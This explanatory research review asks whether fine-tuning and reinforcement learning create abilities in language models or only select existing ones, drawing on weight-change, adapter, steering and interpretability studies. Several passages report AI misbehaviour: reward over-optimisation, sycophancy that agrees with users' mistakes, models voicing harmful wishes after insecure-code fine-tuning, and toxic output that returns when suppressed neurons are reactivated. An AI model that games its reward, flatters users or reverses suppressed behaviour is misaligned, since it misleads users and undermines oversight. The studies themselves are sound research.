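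These percentages don't show that the base model would begin a well-organised answer itself, because it was always continuing one that the tuned model had begun. Even at these rates, a 200-token response would contain about 45 tokens that were not the base model's first choice, including about 16 from outside its top three. A single such token can determine whether the response is an explanation or a refusal.

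The paper's second experiment is better evidence. It left the weights unchanged and added three example answers and some general instructions to the prompt. With these, the base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b matched or beat their tuned counterparts on average over qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and engagement. A model can't learn much from a prompt that short, so nearly everything in those answers must have come from pretraining. But presentation counted heavily in the comparison, and it is weak evidence about performance on hard problems.

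Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of worked solutions to tasks with right and wrong answers. In their error analysis of Llama-3, formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes in mathematics kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands. Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems after fine-tuning on 1,000 LIMA examples, and 46.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

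This refutes the idea that a handful of examples brings out everything a model can do, but it is weaker evidence about preference-based fine-tuning, because the extra examples were complete solutions and the models learned from them by next-token prediction. Some of the gain may also have come from selecting abilities the models already had. The same researchers wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. A version they had fine-tuned on older multi-step questions answered 32% correctly, although the fine-tuning data contained none of the news.

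Part of the disagreement came from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the hypothesis left undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length. Given a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

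$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Such a program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or some extra weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the model to compress the prompts and examples, so a token to which the model gives a probability of 50% takes one bit and a one-in-a-thousand token takes about ten. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

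A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. This also answers Raghavendra's group, because a short program can give a large gain even though the last few points require far more information.

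The comparison between stages fits the selection thesis well. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while after post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference. But post-training also raised the best score the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 could reach from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make existing performance easier to reach. Both models' post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, however, which may explain part of both effects.

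Program length is an imperfect measure of a model's existing abilities because it ignores computing time. AlphaZero's code and the rules of chess are short, yet running them produces superhuman play from random weights. A script for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker is also short, however much the model learns from it. The definition is meant to address this by requiring that the task be complex *without* a pretrained model, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues had no practical way to measure that complexity.

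### Choosing a character

In their *persona selection model*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In their view, post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

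Much of their evidence comes from narrow training that changes behaviour broadly. After researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models began to express a wish to harm people, although no training example expressed such a wish. According to the persona account, each example is evidence about what kind of character is writing. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1% of plausible characters are malicious, and that these write insecure code 90% of the time and the others 3% of the time. One insecure program raises the probability of a malicious writer to 23%, and a second raises it to 90%. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of character would supply it, so the examples would not help distinguish them. When researchers added such requests to the training prompts, the broad change in behaviour disappeared.

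Other behaviour is hard to trace to any reward. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", as the people who wrote its training text would.

Several studies from 2026 support the claim that the material for a persona comes from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* found emotional content as easy to detect in the internal activity of base models as in that of tuned models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted patterns of activity for character traits from early checkpoints, and adding these patterns to the finished Olmo-3-7B-Instruct still changed how strongly it expressed the traits. DPO suppressed the traits more than any other training stage. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows why selection is still necessary. It built desired values into the pretraining text from the first token, but at the end of pretraining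 the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the difference between the models appeared only after post-training.

Marks and colleagues reject the most extreme version, in which fine-tuning only conditions the base model on new evidence. In one test, a user's message offered two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a harmful one, and said that a coin flip would decide between them. The model had to complete the user's message with the result of the flip. It wrote the result that selected the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the pretrained model typically gave each result about 50%. The Assistant's preferences don't affect how a user's coin lands, so post-training must have changed more than the model's picture of the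 Assistant.

Marks and colleagues also cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. They expect the view that post-training only elicits existing abilities to weaken as developers scale that stage up. The theory is also hard to refute. When an assistant contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 is 8, Marks and colleagues explain it as a faulty simulation of a sensible character, and almost any strange behaviour could be explained the same way. Most of the evidence from spreading behaviour also comes from training on fixed examples, so it applies to fine-tuning in general more than to preference-based fine-tuning.

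### Why tuned models repeat themselves

Selecting one kind of continuation means losing others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, illustrate this with an assistant that gets five requests for a joke about coffee and tells the one about the coffee that "got mugged" every time. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied the edge of competence.) They blame the raters as well as the algorithm. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so the reward contains a bonus for being typical:

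$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several jokes are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Three jokes that start at 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 66%, 24% and 11% with a power of 2, and at 92%, 7% and 1% with a power of 5. Karan and Du used the same kind of sharpening to get better answers in mathematics, but with equally good jokes it just makes the alternatives rarer.

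*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Raters still tended to find the response with the higher probability under a base model more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. The bias is therefore well supported, but its size is harder to interpret because the estimate uses the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total. For a 100-token response, 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. The power is then only 1.06 for $\beta = 0.1$, but 1.57 for $\beta = 0.01$.

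Fine-tuning would reduce variety even if raters had no preference for typical responses. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one joke to another, and the starting model produces both equally often. The jokes' Bradley–Terry scores differ by $\log 1.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the preferred joke by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the tuned model produces it 98% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning need not have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can make a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, and can also correct either fault. The paper also notes that the loss of variety from preference optimisation persists as preference data grows. We would expect this from the joke example, since more data only makes the 60% figure more certain.

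Much of the variety is still there, however. If a user asks for five jokes *with their probabilities*, the most likely response is a varied list. In creative writing, this request made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one joke or story at a time, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found little variety when models chose one option per call. When a prompt called for a uniformly random choice, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the favourite's score was more than 14 points above the alternative's, making it over a million times as likely. Even doubling the temperature would leave odds of about 1,100 to 1 in its favour.

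Developers can also change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep rare but good responses in the preference data or explicitly reward novelty.

### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards responses unlike any in that set. Pan and colleagues say this forces the reward model to extrapolate, and that small changes in wording can change its scores considerably.

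A reward model's mistake can matter a great deal even if it affects only rare answers. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary answers at 0 but gives 5 to one kind of worthless answer, which the starting model writes once in 10,000 attempts. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes it 1.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it does so 69% of the time, and the average reward is high. This is called *reward over-optimisation*, in which the model gets worse as its reward rises past some point.

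Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this at OpenAI by using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score for the same policies rose at first and then fell. A KL penalty or early stopping limits this decline. An automatic check is harder to exploit than a learned score, which is one reason developers can run RLVR for so much longer.

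Over-optimisation can also reward presentation at the expense of skill. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers to the GSM8K problems, it preferred the LIMA-style model's answers 84% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's less than 1% of the time, although the mathematics-trained model was right about three times as often. Preference labels from such a judge would have trained the more accurate model to improve its presentation. On multi-step factual questions, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model, so the problem depends on the task.

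*Sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, has a similar origin. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one. Even a small preference for agreement can make sycophancy common. If raters favour agreement 60% of the time, then by the same arithmetic as in the joke example, fine-tuning turns a model that agrees in 20% of cases into one that agrees in 94%.

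The ability to be sycophantic is available before preference tuning, since the web contains plenty of flattery. Marks and colleagues note that internal features which respond to sycophantic people in ordinary text also make the Assistant sycophantic when researchers amplify them. The reward can add a policy of working out what a particular user believes and agreeing with it. Sycophancy is sometimes counted against the selection thesis because no developer wanted it, but tuning selects for what raters chose, which may differ from what developers had in mind.

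### Hidden or removed

If preference-based fine-tuning only selects among existing abilities, the ones it selects against should still be in the model. The formula for the best policy supports this, because it never reduces a probability to zero. But real training can also damage an ability, as the RLVR experiments show, where models could no longer solve some problems they had solved before.

A behaviour's absence in ordinary use doesn't show whether tuning removed it or only hid it. A better test is how hard it is to bring the behaviour back. Variety in jokes returns after one extra sentence in the prompt, so tuning had only hidden it. The base model's habit of continuing documents returns just as easily. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.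 Refusals are harder to undo, since even without chat formatting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it had to continue a document that promised instructions for making a biological weapon. That shows strong and general suppression, but not that the knowledge is gone.

Further training is a stronger test than prompting of whether tuning hid a skill or removed it. The skill was hidden if a few dozen examples restore it when it originally took millions to learn. If relearning it takes as much data as a model that never had it would need, then for practical purposes the tuning removed it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure on models with public weights to find out how much shorter the program for a dangerous task becomes when its author has the weights. If it becomes no shorter, releasing the weights hasn't made the task easier.

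## What changes inside the network

Behavioural tests often don't show whether reinforcement learning created a skill or brought out one the model already had. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks, either by comparing the weights before and after this training or by recording the *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text. If a reward only selects among existing abilities, training on it should leave most of the network's internal workings unchanged.

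### How many weights change

The simplest measurement takes two saved copies of a model, one from before a training stage and one from after it, and counts the weights whose values are the same in both. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for publicly released models. They counted two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001:

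| Training stage | Model | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| SFT | Several | 6–15% |

The remaining 14% of R1-Zero's weights still comes to about 94 billion numbers.

They then repeated the training from the starting model, but allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to move. With PRIME, a method that also rewards individual steps, this restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the full run. The two final models agreed on 90.5% of their weights, and on all of them when the tolerance was ten times looser. Reinforcement learning moves weights so little that the looser tolerance may hide much of the training itself, so the full agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The experiment does show that the other weights didn't need to change, although identifying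 them took a full run.

Training seems to change fewer weights when the model already finds the text likely, whichever loss developers use, so the reward may not be the main reason reinforcement learning changes so few. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct solutions with the ordinary next-token loss, 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Some of these models came from other developers, though, so the training settings also differed.

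### What rounding hides

Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. If a change is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, rounding removes it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows that this rounding matters at the small learning rates typical of reinforcement learning. One training step in the paper moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, but a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

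In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the weights' 16-bit values stayed the same between steps. The training software also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which small changes accumulate, so more weights change over a whole run. They cite another group's finding that updates are no longer sparse when developers use 32-bit numbers throughout.

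In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate. They also replaced the fixed tolerance with one proportional to each weight, and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged. The lowest figures came from ProRL's models, in which more than 60% of the weights had changed. Whether reinforcement learning alters only a small part of the network therefore depends on the number format and the training run.

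### Where the changes fall

The visible changes also follow a pattern that rounding only partly explains. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. It can be split into separate input–output patterns, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one, and the strongest are called its *principal directions*. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly altered these directions or their strengths, while SFT altered both much more. Reinforcement learning mostly changed weights that contributed little to the principal directions, along with weights that were small to begin with. Rounding partly explains the visible changes in small weights, since a smaller weight needs a smaller change to show up.

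Zhu and colleagues also compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and reinforcement learning methods. In the layer they examined, for any two runs, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. When they rotated the weights of certain layers without changing the network's output, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. Pretraining therefore influences which weights change later.

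Two reinforcement learning runs can change the same weights and still teach their models different things. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changes two runs make to the same layer are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they point in unrelated directions. For example, if one run raises two weights by the same amount, and another raises the first and lowers the second by that amount, the changes are orthogonal even though both runs changed the same weights.

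### Training a tiny adapter

Instead of measuring how much full training changes, researchers can limit the change in advance and see whether the model still learns. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the total is about 3 million trainable numbers, or 0.04% of the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that rank-1 adapters can match full reinforcement learning, which fits the argument that a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per rollout. *Tina* used adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and got results competitive with other reinforcement learning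 models built on the same base.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the change full reinforcement learning makes to each matrix has more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This can be consistent with the adapter results because rank counts every independent pattern in a change, however weak. Full training can make thousands of weak changes in each matrix, and the adapter results suggest that most of them aren't necessary.

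Zhu and colleagues think small adapters work because the useful changes lie outside the principal directions and barely alter the strongest patterns. They tested this with PiSSA, a version of LoRA that targets the principal directions. It did no better than ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed. They are more cautious about how far small adapters can match full training, saying that one is enough "at least in the short run".

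### A small change can have a large effect

The adapter's three million numbers, at two bytes each, take up 6 megabytes, about as much as a million words of plain text. That is too small to hold most of what a model learns from trillions of tokens, so the result is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't need to add a large body of knowledge. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills it already has, because the rules for combining skills can be very short, as with long multiplication, whose rules fit on one page.

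The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of what a model has gained. Zhu and colleagues used rotations to change a layer's weights without changing what the network did. They also examined two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with GRPO. The two performed about equally well in mathematics, but SFT had left 19% of the weights unchanged and GRPO had left 68%.

Small improvements to each step compound over a long solution, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so they can let a model solve problems that it almost never solved before.

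### How far a straight line predicts the result

In a more informative test than counting weights, Nguyen and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning keeps a network in the *lazy regime*, where each weight affects the output in nearly the same way throughout training. A model in this regime learns by adjusting how much it uses its existing features, without developing new ones.

To test this, they compared each trained model with a straight-line approximation based on the starting model:

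$$z_{\text{lin}} = z_0 + \nabla_\theta z_0 \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting model's score for a token, and $\theta - \theta_0$ is the change in the weights. The gradient $\nabla_\theta z_0$ gives how much the score changes per small change in each weight, measured at the starting weights. For example, the same approximation for $w^2$ near $w = 3$ uses a slope of 6. It is close at $w = 3.01$, where it gives 9.06 and the true value is 9.0601, but far off at $w = 6$, where it gives 27 and the true value is 36.

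The KL divergence between the real and approximate predictions was between 0.04 and 0.13 for the models trained with reinforcement learning, and about 13 and 18 for the two SFT models. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' activations much less than SFT did. These results are better evidence for selection than a count of changed weights, because they measure the effects of the changes.

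Even a divergence of 0.05 per token would add up to 50 over a 1,000-token response, so the real model and the approximation could write quite different solutions. The approximation also began to fail during the prolonged training on hard problems, when the model learned to solve new problems and forgot how to solve some old ones. Perhaps short runs mostly reuse existing features, while learning to solve new kinds of problems requires a larger internal change.

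### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to get base models to reason without changing any weights. They used *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a layer's activations while the model generates text. The right vector makes a particular behaviour, such as checking an intermediate result, more likely.

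The experiment had three parts:

1. They used the activations of reasoning models to sort the sentences in their chains of thought into different kinds of reasoning step.
2. For each kind of step, they found a vector that made a base model more likely to produce it.
3. They had the base model write a solution, and used the reasoning model's activations to decide when to add which vector.

The experiments tested three base models and four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH500. In the best case, steering only 12% of the tokens recovered 91% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. For example, if a base model solved 50% of the problems and a reasoning model solved 90%, recovering 91% of the gap would raise the base model to about 86%.

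Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most of the reasoning mechanisms and that later training teaches a model when to use them. The evidence for the first claim is good, because the base model's own weights carried out the steps. But the reasoning model still determined the timing. Steering 12% of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution means 120 interventions, each of which can give the base model information about what to do next. Working out what to do next is often the hard part, as with Qu's models, which could carry out operations F and G almost perfectly but solved none of the problems that combined them.

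The choice of models and benchmarks also limits the conclusion. Most of the reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what a reward adds on its own. Base models can solve most GSM8K and MATH500 problems within a modest number of attempts, so amplification would be enough to explain the improvement on those problems even without any steering experiment.

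### Features that appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the most direct claim that reinforcement learning builds something new inside a network. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 58 steps and tracked its activations with a *sparse autoencoder*. This second network learns a dictionary of features, 24,576 in this case, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. People can often interpret a feature from the text on which it is most active. The version used here encourages some features to stay stable across neighbouring tokens, since a step of reasoning usually spans more than one token.

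They gave every feature a score for its connection to reasoning. The score takes the feature's share of all activity on words typical of reasoning and subtracts its share on other words. It also favours features that respond to many kinds of reasoning words. Thirteen features scored close to zero in the first few checkpoints and clearly above zero by the end. The researchers describe four of them:

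- One responds to the phrase that introduces a boxed final answer.
- Another responds to openings such as "Identify" and "Determine", which divide a problem into parts.
- A third responds to "we can write" before a new equation.
- The last responds to words that announce an action, such as "test" and "using".

A feature can be active in an early checkpoint and still score near zero. If it accounts for 0.1% of the activity on reasoning words and 0.1% on other words, the two shares cancel, and its score can later rise because the model starts using it in different places. Low early scores therefore don't rule out re-weighting, and they are too weak to support the researchers' claim that reinforcement learning built these features from scratch.

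The researchers trained the dictionary only on the final checkpoint, so it may miss an earlier version of the same feature that points in a slightly different direction. They also chose the thirteen features because their scores rose from near zero, so the selection partly explains why all thirteen curves rise.

The four descriptions suggest changes in how the model writes. Before training, it solved 65% of MATH-500, so it must have been able to write equations and present an answer. If the researchers measured each checkpoint on its own text, a feature for "we can write" would become more active just because the model used the phrase more often.

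Their comparison of training problems is a further reason for doubt. They trained separate models on problems that the starting model had solved in all, some or none of eight attempts, and counted the features that emerged in only one of the three:

| Training problems | Features that emerged only here | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (all solved) | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium (some solved) | 4 | 38.1% |
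| Hard (none solved) | 35 | 31.9% |

The starting model averaged 30.9%. Training on hard problems produced by far the most new features and the smallest improvement. Some of the features it strengthened responded to surface details, such as the letters that label points in geometry. It also suppressed more of the existing reasoning features than the other two kinds of training. New features can accompany a loss of ability. In an extreme case, a model trained on a single hard geometry problem learned to give an answer without any working. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 score fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

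A better test would be to train one dictionary on the activations of both the base model and the final model, then give both models the same text. A feature that responded only in the final model would be a good candidate for something new. Researchers could remove it from the final model to see whether it mattered for solving problems. They could also steer the base model along that feature's direction. If the base model then carried out the relevant step, it already had the machinery to do so, even if it rarely used it.

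### Bypassed or deleted

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues carried out a similar intervention on a preference-trained model. They had used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, produce less toxic text. Each neuron in certain layers of the model adds a fixed vector to the activations when it fires. The researchers found neurons whose vectors pushed the model towards insults and swearing.

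After DPO, those vectors had hardly changed. The model had instead learned to shift its activations slightly, so that the neurons fired less often. When Lee and colleagues made a few of the neurons easier to activate, the toxic text came back. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability rather than removed it, which is what the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) later kept part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Reduced activity in the toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Most of the effect came from small shifts in many other neurons, some of which pushed the output away from toxic text.

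Yang and colleagues also shifted the activations directly, without changing any weights, and this reduced toxicity more than DPO did. Suppression alone can therefore produce the change in behaviour, so DPO didn't have to delete anything. Zhu and colleagues' measurements of larger preference-trained models are consistent with this, since DPO left the strongest patterns in Llama 3 8B's weight matrices almost unchanged. But they didn't test whether a particular ability had survived, and a model can lose an ability without any visible change in those patterns.
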